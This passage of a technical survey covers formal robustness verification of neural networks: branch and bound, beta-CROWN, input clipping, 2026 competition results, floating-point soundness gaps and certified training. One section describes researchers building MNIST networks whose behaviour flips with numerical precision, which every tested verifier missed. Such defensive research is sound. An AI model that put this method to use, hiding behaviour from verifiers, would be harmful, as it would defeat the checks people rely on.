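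The order can change with the network and the implementation. SDP-CROWN belongs near optimised slopes even though it derives from semidefinite programming, and solving a linear program for every neuron can take far more computation than handling PRIMA's selected groups. The size of network a method can analyse also doesn't indicate how useful its bounds are. DeepZ verified 97% of the tested properties on its 88,500-neuron network at radius 0.1, taking 133 seconds on average, whereas α-CROWN analysed the 65,000-neuron network in about 11 seconds but certified almost nothing.

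## Splitting the problem until the answer is decided

Bounds usually get tighter as the region gets smaller. A verifier that can't decide a region can therefore cut it into pieces and bound each piece separately. Researchers call this branch and bound, and it has four steps:

1. Bound the margins over the current piece. If they are all positive for the label in question, the piece is finished.
2. Test some inputs in the piece, usually with an attack. If one of them gets a different label, the whole region is not robust and the search ends.
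3. Split the piece in two if neither step decided it.
4. Repeat with the remaining pieces. If none are left, the region is robust. If time runs out first, the answer is "unknown".

The region is certified only if all its pieces receive the same label. Its candidate set is the union of its pieces' candidate sets. If one piece has the set {1} and another has {2}, the ambiguity is real, because the network assigns both labels within the region.

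### Splitting the input in the threshold example

With t = 0.7, the network always gives label 2, but intervals over the full range of z allow label 1 a score of up to 1. Halving each undecided piece gives the following bounds:

| Range of z | Upper bound on N₁ | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 1 | split |
| [−1, 0] | 0 | finished |
| [0, 1] | 1 | split |
| [0, 0.5] | 0.5 | finished |
| [0.5, 1] | 1 | split |
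| [0.5, 0.75] | 0.75 | split |
| [0.75, 1] | 0.5 | finished |
| [0.5, 0.625] | 0.625 | finished |
| [0.625, 0.75] | 0.5 | finished |

Five finished pieces cover the region, so label 2 is certified. With t = 0.3, the search ends sooner because the verifier finds a counterexample at z = 0.5, the middle of [0, 1]. Label 1 has the highest score there, 0.5.

The hardest piece is the one that starts at z = 0.5. If its width is w, intervals give an upper bound of 0.5 + w, so pieces narrower than t − 0.5 are always enough. With equal pieces, this takes just over 20 pieces for t = 0.6 and just over 200 for t = 0.51. Halving only the undecided pieces reduces the totals to 6 pieces for t = 0.6 and 9 for t = 0.51. At t = 0.5 no number of pieces is enough, because the two scores tie at z = 0.5 and the bound never falls to 0.5.

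### Too many inputs to split

Halving the range of every input once gives 2 pieces for one input and 32 for five, but about 10⁹²⁴ for the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. A verifier can choose which inputs to halve, but halving one achieves little when there are many. If a neuron adds up 784 pixels with equal weights, halving the range of one pixel narrows the neuron's interval by only about 0.06%.

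Verifiers for image networks therefore usually split each unstable ReLU into an "on" case and an "off" case, neither of which needs a triangle relaxation. PyRAT, for example, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks, according to Ladner and colleagues.

In the threshold example, one such split is enough if the verifier also optimises the slopes of its linear bounds. Suppose it splits the first ReLU:

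- If z ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0. Since h₂ is never negative, N₁ = h₁ − 2h₂ is at most 0.
- If z ≥ 0, then h₁ = z. The lower line h₂ ≥ 0.5(z − 0.5) gives N₁ ≤ z − (z − 0.5) = 0.5.

The larger of the two bounds, 0.5, is the exact maximum, so the verifier certifies label 2 for every t above 0.5.

### Using the split in the bounds

The choice of ReLU matters. Suppose the verifier splits the second ReLU instead and looks at the case z ≥ 0.5. Then h₂ = z − 0.5, and the first ReLU's upper line is still 0.5z + 0.5, so

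N₁ ≤ 1.5 − 1.5z.

This bound is useful only if the verifier enforces the condition that z is at least 0.5. Ordinary bound propagation ignores this condition and takes the maximum over the whole range [−1, 1], which gives 3, a worse bound than before the split.

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solves this problem by adding a multiple of the condition to the bound. In the example, when z ≥ 0.5, the new term is β(z − 0.5) for any β ≥ 0. This term is never negative, so the upper bound stays valid. With β = 1.5, the z terms cancel and the bound becomes 0.75. When z ≤ 0.5, adding β(0.5 − z) with β = 0.5 lowers the bound from 1 to 0.75.

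A real network needs one multiplier for each split ReLU. The verifier uses the gradient to search for good multipliers and slopes together. As with the slopes alone, it can stop at any time and still have a valid bound. The best values give the same bound as a linear program that also includes the split conditions and uses the same intermediate bounds (the bounds on the ReLU inputs).

The multipliers also let the verifier rule out impossible cases. The first ReLU can't be off (z ≤ 0) while the second is on (z ≥ 0.5), but a verifier that ignores these conditions gets N₁ = 1 − 2z and an upper bound of 3. β-CROWN can add −β₁z for the first condition and β₂(z − 0.5) for the second. With β₂ = β₁ + 2, the upper bound becomes −0.5β₁, which falls without limit as β₁ grows, so the verifier can discard the case for any t.

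This makes the method complete for ReLU networks. There are finitely many cases, and once the method has split every unstable ReLU, each remaining case is either impossible or a linear problem it can solve exactly.

Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN on three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 properties each and a limit of one hour per property. An older method, which solves a linear program for each case, left 36%, 49% and 39% of the properties undecided. With the same rule for choosing ReLUs, β-CROWN left 6%, 3% and 0% undecided. On the first network, β-CROWN examined about 510,000 cases per property on average and took 226 seconds, while the older method examined about 1,000 and took 2,368 seconds. Some of this speed comes from running on a graphics processor. A better rule, which tries out a few promising splits before choosing one, reduced β-CROWN's averages to about 208,000 cases and 118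 seconds.

If splitting stops early, the worst bound among the current pieces still holds for the whole region. On one small convolutional MNIST network, linear bounds without splitting certified 15.8% of 1,000 images, PRIMA's joint relaxations certified 59.8%, and β-CROWN certified 72.7% in about 7 seconds per image. At most 73.2% could be robust, because the network misclassified the other images or attacks succeeded on them, so β-CROWN left only 0.5% of the images undecided.

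### Discarding parts of a piece

In the example, splitting the second ReLU gave 0.75 rather than 0.5 because the first ReLU's upper line was still the one computed for all z in [−1, 1]. Verifiers commonly keep such intermediate bounds after a split because recomputing them for every piece takes too long. *Clip-and-Verify* turns the split into a condition on the inputs and uses it to shrink the input range. When z ≤ 0.5, the range becomes [−1, 0.5] and the first ReLU's upper line becomes (z + 1)/3, which gives N₁ ≤ 0.5. When z ≥ 0.5, the first ReLU is stable and N₁ = 1 − z, which is also at most 0.5.

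The method can also discard inputs that the verifier has already certified. With t = 0.7, DeepPoly's bound for the unsplit example is N₁ ≤ 0.5z + 0.5. This is below 0.7 when z < 0.4, which proves label 2 for those inputs. A standard verifier would still carry the whole range into the next round, because the bound reaches 1 at z = 1. Clipping leaves only [0.4, 1]. On that range the first ReLU is stable, and DeepPoly's rule gives N₁ ≤ 1 − z, which is at most 0.6, so the verifier certifies label 2 for the remaining inputs without splitting.

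With several inputs, a linear condition cuts off a slanted part of the box. *Clip-and-Verify* handles what is left in two ways:

- Relaxed clipping covers it with the smallest possible box. To find the new limit for one input, it sets all the others to the values that make the condition easiest to satisfy.
- Complete clipping keeps the slanted cut and uses it to bound selected neurons directly. This gives tighter bounds but takes more computation.

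Complete clipping finds the exact bound for a single condition by sorting at most as many numbers as there are inputs. For several conditions, it improves one multiplier at a time. In one comparison, this took 0.0028 seconds per round, against 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear-programming solver limited to ten iterations, with similar accuracy.

The following results are for networks with few enough inputs for input splitting to work. They concern the stability of a drone controller, aircraft collision avoidance, and computer systems such as databases.

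| Benchmark | Pieces, no clipping | Relaxed | Complete | Time, relaxed | Time, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 142.3 million | 66.4 million | 5.3 million | 98 s | 84 s |
| Collision avoidance | 7.2 million | 2.6 million | 1.5 million | 150 s | 169 s |
| Computer systems | 4.4 million | 2.3 million | 2.1 million | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always needed the fewest pieces, with reductions of up to 96%, but it was the faster of the two on only one benchmark. On a harder drone problem, α,β-CROWN failed to finish within three days without clipping, but with complete clipping it finished in about 22 hours after processing more than 1.1 billion pieces.

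The method also works with ReLU splits on images. When added to a version of α,β-CROWN that already tightened its bounds with extra constraints, it raised the number of proofs out of 200 from 121 to 131 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and from 138 to 144 on TinyImageNet. Attacks ruled out proofs for all but 168 of the CIFAR-100 cases and 157 of the TinyImageNet cases, so 37 and 13 were still undecided.

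### Solved and unsolved cases in 2026

The July 2026 competition tested these methods under a common time limit. Each test case asked whether a property holds for a given network and region. Ladner and colleagues report that a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and "unknown", a timeout or a crash earned 0. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists the same scores. Guessing raises the expected score only if the guess has more than a 93.75% chance of being right, so a verifier with loose bounds does better to abstain.

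The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track (93.8%). Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and it received no penalties. α,β-CROWN did less well on most of the image-classification benchmarks than on the track as a whole:

| Benchmark | Cases | Average time limit | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
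|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 20.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 11.5% |
| Networks with certified training | 60 | 360 s | 27 | 11 | 36.7% |
| Fully connected networks | 180 | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 15.6% |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 20.0% |
| VGGNet16 (138 million parameters) | 18 | 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 38.5% |

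A large network isn't necessarily hard to verify. VGGNet16 has by far the most parameters, but some of its cases change only a single pixel. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters each but are difficult, partly because they contain nonlinear functions other than ReLU.

Only two tools beat α,β-CROWN on any of these benchmarks. Vibecheck solved one more TinyImageNet case, and ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases. ACT's proofs may be correct, but the competition had little means of catching false ones. The designers of the vision-transformer benchmark had removed images for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that unsound verifiers may go undetected on the remaining cases. There is further reason for caution because ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks and solved only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 cases.

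One entry, SuperSimple, never splits, so its results give an idea of how much splitting contributes. It runs an attack and then computes linear bounds with optimised slopes. It proved 54 properties on the collision-avoidance networks, while α,β-CROWN proved 139. It proved none on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet or the networks with certified training. The gap on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet is larger than it would be on random images, because the designers had removed cases that simple linear bounds could prove. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor.

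### Complete in theory, undecided in practice

PyRAT is complete for ReLU networks, yet it left 40.5% of the CIFAR-100 cases unsolved, because the search can take too long. Fifty unstable ReLUs can have about 10¹⁵ on/off combinations. In the drone-controller test above, α,β-CROWN without clipping handled about 1.2 million pieces per second. At that speed, checking every combination would take 29 years, and larger networks take longer per piece. A verifier rarely has to check them all, because one good bound can settle many at once, but the number of checks it will need can't be predicted.

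A ReLU becomes linear after one split, but a smooth activation function such as the sigmoid stays curved on every piece, however small. Further splitting can bring the bounds arbitrarily close to the true values, but if the smallest margin is exactly zero, as at t = 0.5 in the threshold example, the verifier may never reach an answer.

### When the deployed network rounds differently

Because computers round numbers, a deployed network can still assign a second label within a certified region. Suppose t = 0.50000001 in the threshold example. Label 2 wins for every z, and one ReLU split proves it. But in the common 32-bit format, t rounds to 0.5. Both scores are then 0.5 at z = 0.5, and a program that breaks ties in favour of the smaller label number returns label 1.

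The order of operations matters too. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because adding 1 to 2⁵³ has no effect after rounding, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. A network adds many numbers in every layer, and the order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of images processed together.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that careful rounding inside the verifier doesn't solve this. Even with pessimistic rounding, which PyRAT can use, the deployed network may add the same numbers in a different order and produce a value outside the computed interval.

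To test verifiers, researchers altered an MNIST classifier so that its behaviour depended on numerical precision or the order of addition. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at another. All eight verifiers tested, including DeepZ, DeepPoly and β-CROWN, missed this change. All eight also missed the hardest of three changes that depended on the order of addition, although that one did not show up in any of the deployment settings tested.

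These networks were built to deceive, so the results don't show how often certificates fail for ordinary networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that rounding differences are large enough to invalidate many of verifiers' safety proofs, although such tiny differences shouldn't matter for a network with a comfortable margin.

There are several proposed repairs:

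- If the deployed network always uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations, the verifier can follow them exactly. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are then sound for the deployed network as well.
- The verifier can analyse the program that runs the network, usually written in C. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* explains that the standard exchange format for networks, ONNX, leaves out details that such a proof needs.
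- Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a set number of decimal or binary places, can keep the rounding error within known limits.
- *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses certificates that rely on a limit on how quickly the scores can change.

A verifier could also require a margin larger than the greatest possible rounding error. This would turn some proofs with small margins back into ambiguous outputs and lower the certified accuracy.

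Rounding also affects counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted region, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the region's limits exactly, and the organisers compute the network's output with a fixed version of the software. If the output misses the required condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against another tool's proof.

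## Training networks whose bounds stay tight

Tighter bounds and splitting both take the network as given. Another way to reduce spurious ambiguity is to change the network, because two networks can compute the same function and still get very different bounds. For z in [−1, 1], we can also write the first score in the threshold example as

N₁(z) = ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(z − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − z)).

The inner ReLUs' outputs lie in [0, 0.5] and [0, 1.5]. The outer ReLU's input therefore lies in [−1.5, 0.5] and its output in [0, 0.5], which is the true range. Interval propagation certifies label 2 in the rewritten network for every t above 0.5 without splitting, whereas in the original network it did so only for t above 1.

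### Networks with tight interval bounds exist

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, prove that such a network always exists if we accept a small error. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any error δ > 0. Then there is a ReLU network n such that, for every box B in the set,

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n#(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

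where l and u are the smallest and largest values of f on B, and n#(B) is the interval computed for n. If B is a single point, this reduces to the classical universal approximation theorem, which says that some network comes within δ of f everywhere.

If f is the margin of a robust classifier and n is the network that approximates it, interval propagation certifies n on any region where f stays above δ. Baader and colleagues conclude that for every trained network there is another with about the same accuracy, which interval propagation can certify about as well as a complete verifier can certify the original.

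The construction cuts the range of f into horizontal slices, each at most δ/2 high. For each slice, it builds a small network that outputs 1 where f lies above the slice and 0 where f lies below it. This network is a sum of bumps, each of which equals 1 on one box of a fine grid and drops to 0 before the next grid points. Interval arithmetic would add up the ranges of overlapping bumps, so the network caps the sum at 1 with the formula 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Each slice can then loosen a bound by at most δ/2. For any box, only two slices near the lower bound and two near the upper bound loosen the bounds at all, so each bound is off by at most δ.

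*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to most common activation functions. The proof uses increasing functions that level off at both ends, such as the sigmoid, and functions that can be combined to form one, such as ReLU. Multiplying the input by a large number makes such a function close to a step, and the difference between two shifted steps is close to 1 on an interval and close to 0 elsewhere. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) gives a counterpart for networks that compute with rounded numbers.

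These constructions are far too large for images. With 784 pixels and only two grid cells per pixel, the grid already has about 10²³⁶ boxes. Wang and colleagues also show that no program can quickly convert arbitrary networks into ones with tight interval bounds. Running interval propagation on a converted network would approximate the original network's range. For outputs between 0 and 1 and an allowed error below 0.5, they prove that approximating this range is harder than the NP-complete problems, under a standard assumption. Training doesn't need such a converter, because it can look for a suitable network from the start.

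### What intervals cannot certify

The rewritten threshold network still has loose bounds on some smaller boxes. For z in [0.25, 0.75], the true range of N₁ is [0.25, 0.5], but interval arithmetic gives [0, 0.5]. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that some looseness of this kind is unavoidable.

Mirman and colleagues give an example with three points, −2, 0 and 2, and a network whose output should be negative at the outer points and positive at 0. The function 1 − |x| does this, and its sign is constant within any radius below 1 of each point. But no ReLU network of any size or depth allows interval proofs for all three points at every radius below 1. Such a network would have to output 0 at both −1 and 1, where its sign changes. They prove that if a ReLU network gives the same value at two inputs, interval propagation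 over some box strictly between them produces an interval containing that value. So the computed interval for some box strictly inside [−1, 1] contains 0, and the proof for the point 0 fails on that box.

A small network shows why this doesn't contradict the approximation theorem. Let

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(kx − k + 1) − ReLU(−kx − k + 1).

With k = 1, this is 1 − |x|. For x in [−r, r], intervals allow both ReLUs to equal r at once, so the lower bound is 1 − 2r, which gives a proof only for r below 0.5. With k = 50, both ReLUs stay at 0 until |x| passes 0.98, and the output then falls steeply to 0 at |x| = 1. Intervals now certify all three points at every radius below 0.99. In general the limit is 1 − 1/(2k), which approaches 1 as k grows, but no single network reaches 1. Near radius 1 the true margin shrinks to 0, so any fixed error δ is eventually too large for a proof.

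The theorem of Mirman and colleagues does not establish why certified networks have low accuracy, though they present it as an explanation. Benchmarks use a fixed radius, and if images with different labels are more than twice that radius apart, the approximation theorem provides a network that interval analysis can certify. The obstacle is then the size of that network or the difficulty of finding it.

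Depth also affects what intervals can prove. Mirman and colleagues consider points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, whose outputs alternate between −1 and 1. A network with one hidden layer can be robust at every radius below 1 for any number of such points. But intervals can't prove this at radius α if there are at least 2/α + 5 points (rounded up), which is 9 points at radius 0.5 and 25 at radius 0.1. Once a ReLU is on, it stays on for all inputs further in the same direction and widens the interval at each of them. More layers can cap this growth, as the cap on the bumps does.

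Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) ask in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* which piecewise linear functions can be represented by a network whose bounds are exact on every box. The table gives their answers and, in the last cell, a later result by Mao and colleagues on joint relaxations.

| Bounds | One input, monotone | One input, convex | One input, any shape | Several inputs |
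|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no | no |
| DeepPoly with a fixed lower line | yes | yes | open in 2023 | no |
| Triangle for each ReLU | yes | yes | open in 2023 | no |
| Joint relaxation of several neurons | yes | yes | yes | yes |

With several inputs, even max(x, y) has no network for which the triangle relaxation gives exact bounds on every box. For example, when max is written as y + ReLU(x − y) and both inputs are in [0, 1], intervals give an upper bound of 2 and the triangle gives 1.5, but the true maximum is 1. This is surprising because max never decreases in either input, so its exact range on a box can be found by evaluating it at two corners. As with intervals, these results rule out only exact bounds. The other relaxations in the table can be at least as tight as intervals, so networks with nearly exact bounds exist for them too.

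### Training on the bounds

Certified training looks for a network with tight bounds by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce a loss. For an image with label y, the usual loss is the cross-entropy,

log(1 + Σ exp(Nᵢ − N_y)),

where the sum runs over all labels i other than y. The loss is small if label y scores well above the others. Certified training replaces each margin N_y − Nᵢ with the lower bound mᵢ that the verifier computes for the whole region:

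log(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)).

This value is at least as high as the ordinary loss of any input in the region. If it falls below log 2 (about 0.693), the sum is below 1, so every mᵢ is positive and the image is certified. Interval propagation consists of sums, products, absolute values and ReLUs, so a training program can compute how the bounds change with each weight, just as it does for ordinary outputs.

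Each mᵢ equals the true smallest margin minus the looseness of the bound, so training can reduce the loss by making the network more robust or by making its bounds tighter. Suppose an input reaches an output along two paths, with total weights 3 and −2. The output changes at rate 1, but its computed interval widens at rate 5. Weights of 1 and 0 would leave the output unchanged and make its interval five times narrower, which can lower the loss in certified training but not in ordinary training. Melis and colleagues cite evidence that interval-based training brings the computed intervals closer to the true ranges, while training without intervals doesn't. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues also find that certified networks have fewer active neurons, and a ReLU that stays at 0 throughout a region adds no width to the intervals.

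The bounds of an untrained network are usually very wide, which makes training unstable. Kaulen and colleagues describe how Gowal and colleagues dealt with this in 2018. They raised the radius slowly from 0, over hundreds of passes through the training data, and used the loss

κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × bound loss,

with κ falling from 1 to 0 along the way. Later work shortened this schedule with better starting weights and a penalty that keeps the bounds under control early on.

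CROWN-IBP, published in 2020, computes intervals for the hidden layers and uses CROWN's tighter linear bounds only for the final margins. This avoids a separate pass back to the input for every hidden neuron. As the radius grows, a second weight, β, shifts the loss from the linear bounds to plain intervals.

The same idea works for networks that don't assign labels. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues train controllers with a penalty on the size of the computed output set. They could verify these controllers for perturbations up to nine times larger than for controllers trained with standard reinforcement learning.

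### Mixing attacks with bounds

A loss based on interval bounds also penalises looseness that a better verifier could remove after training. Newer methods are designed to produce networks that branch and bound can verify, even if intervals alone can't, so they weaken this penalty by including adversarial attacks in training.

SABR, published in 2023, first uses an attack to find an input in the region with a high loss. It then computes intervals only for a small box around that input, whose radius is a fraction τ of the full one. MTL-IBP, published in 2024, instead adds up two losses:

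(1 − α) × loss at the attacked input + α × bound loss for the full region.

We can compare these losses on the original threshold network, with t = 0.7 and label 2 as the correct answer. The worst input is z = 0.5, where label 1 scores 0.5, and we assume the attack finds it.

| Loss | Inputs used | Lower bound on the margin | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only | z = 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.598 |
| SABR, τ = 0.1 | [0.4, 0.6] | 0.1 | 0.644 |
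| Intervals | [−1, 1] | −0.3 | 0.854 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.1 | z = 0.5 and [−1, 1] | 0.2 and −0.3 | 0.624 |

The SABR and MTL-IBP losses can underestimate the worst-case loss, because the attack may miss the worst input. This can't produce a false certificate, because a separate verifier checks the trained network on the full region.

De Palma describes such losses as expressive, meaning that the loss increases continuously from the attack loss to the interval loss as α rises from 0 to 1. The best values of α can be very small. Melis and colleagues tested eight values between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet with their own mixed loss. As α fell, accuracy rose both on unchanged images and under attack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply. Too much weight on the bounds can lower even certified accuracy, since misclassified images don't count toward it.

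Training with a robust teacher network also helps. De Palma compared networks trained with and without a teacher, using the same mixed loss and six training runs for each. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher raised average accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. On TinyImageNet, accuracy rose from 41.31% to 43.86% and certified accuracy from 26.45% to 27.61%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy rose by about one point, but the change in certified accuracy was well within the variation between runs.

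Melis and colleagues suggest why their own version, in which the student matches the teacher's probabilities, helps. The usual attack loss keeps falling as the margin grows, however large the margin already is. But when a teacher gives a picture a 90% probability of showing a cat and a 10% probability of showing a dog, the student's target is a finite margin of log 9, or about 2.2. A finite target may make the loss smoother and easier to minimise.

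### Tighter bounds can train worse networks

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) reports that training with intervals often gives better results than training with DeepZ or CROWN, which are usually tighter. This is surprising because tighter bounds penalise the network less for looseness, so they might be expected to improve training. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) reports that intervals give both higher accuracy and higher certified accuracy.

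The proposed explanation is that tighter relaxations make the loss harder to minimise. The loss can jump when a weight changes slightly, bend sharply, and be so sensitive to the weights that gradient descent meets many more local minima.

A single neuron can make the bound jump. Suppose z ranges over [−1, 1] and the network computes ReLU(z + b) − z. DeepPoly's lower line for the ReLU depends on the sign of b. If b is 0 or slightly negative, the line is 0 and the lower bound on the output is −1. If b is slightly positive, the line is z + b and the lower bound is b. An arbitrarily small change in b can therefore move the bound by about 1. When b is slightly negative, the gradient of the bound with respect to b is zero, even though a slightly positive b would give a much better bound. The interval lower bound is −1 on both sides of 0, so it has no jump, but it is looser when b is positive.

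Gaussian loss smoothing replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over small random changes to those weights. In the example, the averaged bound is about −0.5 at b = 0 and rises smoothly from −1 to about 0 as b increases, so its gradient points towards the better value. However, estimating the average takes extra evaluations of the loss at every training step.

Theoretical results also suggest that tighter relaxations could help. For convex functions of one input, Baader and colleagues show that far more networks have exact bounds under the triangle relaxation than under DeepPoly with a fixed lower line. They suggest that training with tighter bounds would give better networks if someone solved the optimisation problem, although their negative result for several inputs limits how much single-neuron relaxations can offer. Smoothing has not displaced intervals so far, and in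 2026 Kaulen and colleagues still describe the leading methods as based on interval propagation. The mixed losses also reduce the penalty for looseness, as tighter bounds were expected to do, but without the harder optimisation.

### Results in 2026

Each method has settings, such as α or τ, that trade accuracy against certified accuracy, so comparing one network per method can be misleading. *CTBENCH* made comparisons fairer by running all methods in the same software and tuning them systematically. Kaulen and colleagues searched for the whole range of good trade-offs, training up to 300 networks for each method and benchmark. The table gives accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent. All networks share the same basic seven-layer design.

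| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: *CTBENCH* | Retuned | CIFAR-10, 8/255: *CTBENCH* | Retuned | TinyImageNet, 1/255: *CTBENCH* | Retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 67.5 / 56.0 | 69.2 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 26.8 / 19.8 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6 / 57.1 | 76.3 / 60.9 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 28.4 / 22.1 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 80.2 / 64.4 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 56.1 / 34.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 | 42.1 / 27.4 |
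| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 36.0 / 27.7 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

Better tuning sometimes matters as much as a new method. It raised CROWN-IBP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 by almost nine points and its certified accuracy by almost four. For the older methods, much of the gain came from keeping some weight on the ordinary loss for longer, a step that later work had dropped as unnecessary. Training with a larger radius than the one used for testing also influenced the results.

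Tuning also affects claims about the newest methods. In June 2026, Melis and colleagues reported the best certified accuracy for ReLU networks on all their benchmarks, comparing their method mostly with the *CTBENCH* figures. Their 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is still higher than every retuned result in the table, but their 28.19% on TinyImageNet is below the retuned MTL-IBP's 30.67%. The comparison isn't quite fair to their method, because Kaulen and colleagues chose the retuned settings from many more trials and used the test images to do so.

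At larger radii, progress has almost stopped. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the best certified accuracy reported by 2019 was 32.04%, according to Baader, Mirman and Vechev. Melis and colleagues' best result with ReLU networks is 35.84%, and interval training, a method from 2018, reaches 35.35% when retuned. On MNIST at radius 0.3, interval training reaches 94.00% and Melis and colleagues' method reaches 93.98%.

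SortNet, an older design whose output by construction can't change faster than its input, does much better than ReLU networks at 8/255, with a certified accuracy of 40.39% and an accuracy of 54.84%. But at 2/255 it certifies only 56.94%, about eight points less than the best ReLU networks. De Palma takes SortNet's lead at 8/255 as a sign that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at that radius.

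### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Each teacher network has the same architecture as its student and already resists attacks, so the difference in their accuracy shows roughly how much accuracy a network loses when its robustness is made provable. In the earlier comparison by Melis and colleagues, the loss on MNIST was only 0.2 points at radius 0.1 and 0.6 at radius 0.3. On the other benchmarks, it ranged from 6.7 points on TinyImageNet to 19.9 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On ImageNet64, a version of ImageNet shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, De Palma's student has an accuracy of 28.17%, compared with 40.30% for its teacher.

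The total loss of accuracy is larger if adversarial training has already made the teacher less accurate. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers exceed 95% accuracy, as Mirman and colleagues note, but those classifiers use other architectures. The students are also less robust to attacks than their teachers on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, although on MNIST at radius 0.3 the student does 0.8 points better.

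The errors also seem to have a common source. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues find that certified networks make many of the same mistakes, so switching to another training method would correct only some of them.

How much accuracy to give up for certified accuracy is partly a choice. On TinyImageNet, moving from the retuned SABR network in the table to the retuned MTL-IBP network lowers accuracy by 2.4 points and raises certified accuracy by 3.3 points. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the trade-off can be much worse. Kaulen and colleagues list two SABR networks there, one with 81.96% accuracy and 64.11% certified accuracy, the other with 80.15% and 64.44%, so the second gives up 1.8 points of accuracy for a third of a point of certified accuracy.

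## Accepting a set or category of labels

Tighter bounds, splitting and certified training all aim to reduce the candidate set to one label, but some tasks don't need that much. Even an ambiguous output usually rules out some labels. If all the remaining ones would be acceptable, we can accept the region as it stands. The argument goes as follows:

1. The candidate set contains every label that the network gives anywhere in the region.
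2. For this input, some set T of labels is tolerable, meaning that returning any label in T would do no serious harm.
3. If the candidate set lies inside T, every answer the network can give in the region is therefore tolerable.

Step 1 follows from the soundness of the bounds, and step 3 only compares two sets. Step 2 is a claim about the task, so no analysis of the network can establish it.

### Stop signs and yield signs

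Marzari and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that reads road signs. For a perturbed image, the score of "stop" lies in [1, 3] and the score of "yield" in [2, 4], so the bounds don't determine which label scores higher. If the bounds rule out all other labels, the candidate set is {stop, yield}. Both labels belong to a category of safety-critical signs, so the verifier can report that the robot will never mistake the sign for one outside that category, such as a 50 mph limit.

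Whether the confusion is harmless depends on what the robot does next. Stopping at a yield sign causes a short delay, but treating a stop sign as a yield sign could cause a crash. The proof doesn't rule out this error, because the network still returns a single label. Marzari and colleagues suggest that the robot could slow down and stop for either sign. The confusion is then harmless, but only because the robot no longer needs to tell the signs apart. Step 2 is therefore a claim about the whole system, including whatever acts on the label.

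### Coherence and abstract coherence

In *Adversities in Abstract Interpretation*, Giacobazzi, Mastroeni and Perantoni (2024) treat the tolerated error as an abstraction of the labels. The analyst chooses a family of categories, and a function ρ sends each set of labels to the smallest category that contains it. The largest category contains all the labels. If two categories overlap, their overlap must also be a category, because otherwise a set of labels that lies in both might have no smallest category containing it.

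A network is coherent on a region if

ρ(labels the network gives in the region) ≠ the set of all labels.

A network is coherent on a region if all the labels it actually outputs there belong to one category that excludes at least one label. If the only categories are the single labels, the empty set and the set of all labels, coherence is the same as local robustness. Neither property requires the answers to be correct. A network that calls a cat a car or a truck throughout the region is coherent if "vehicle" is a category.

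Marzari and colleagues define abstract coherence by putting the candidate set in place of the network's real answers:

ρ(candidate set) ≠ the set of all labels.

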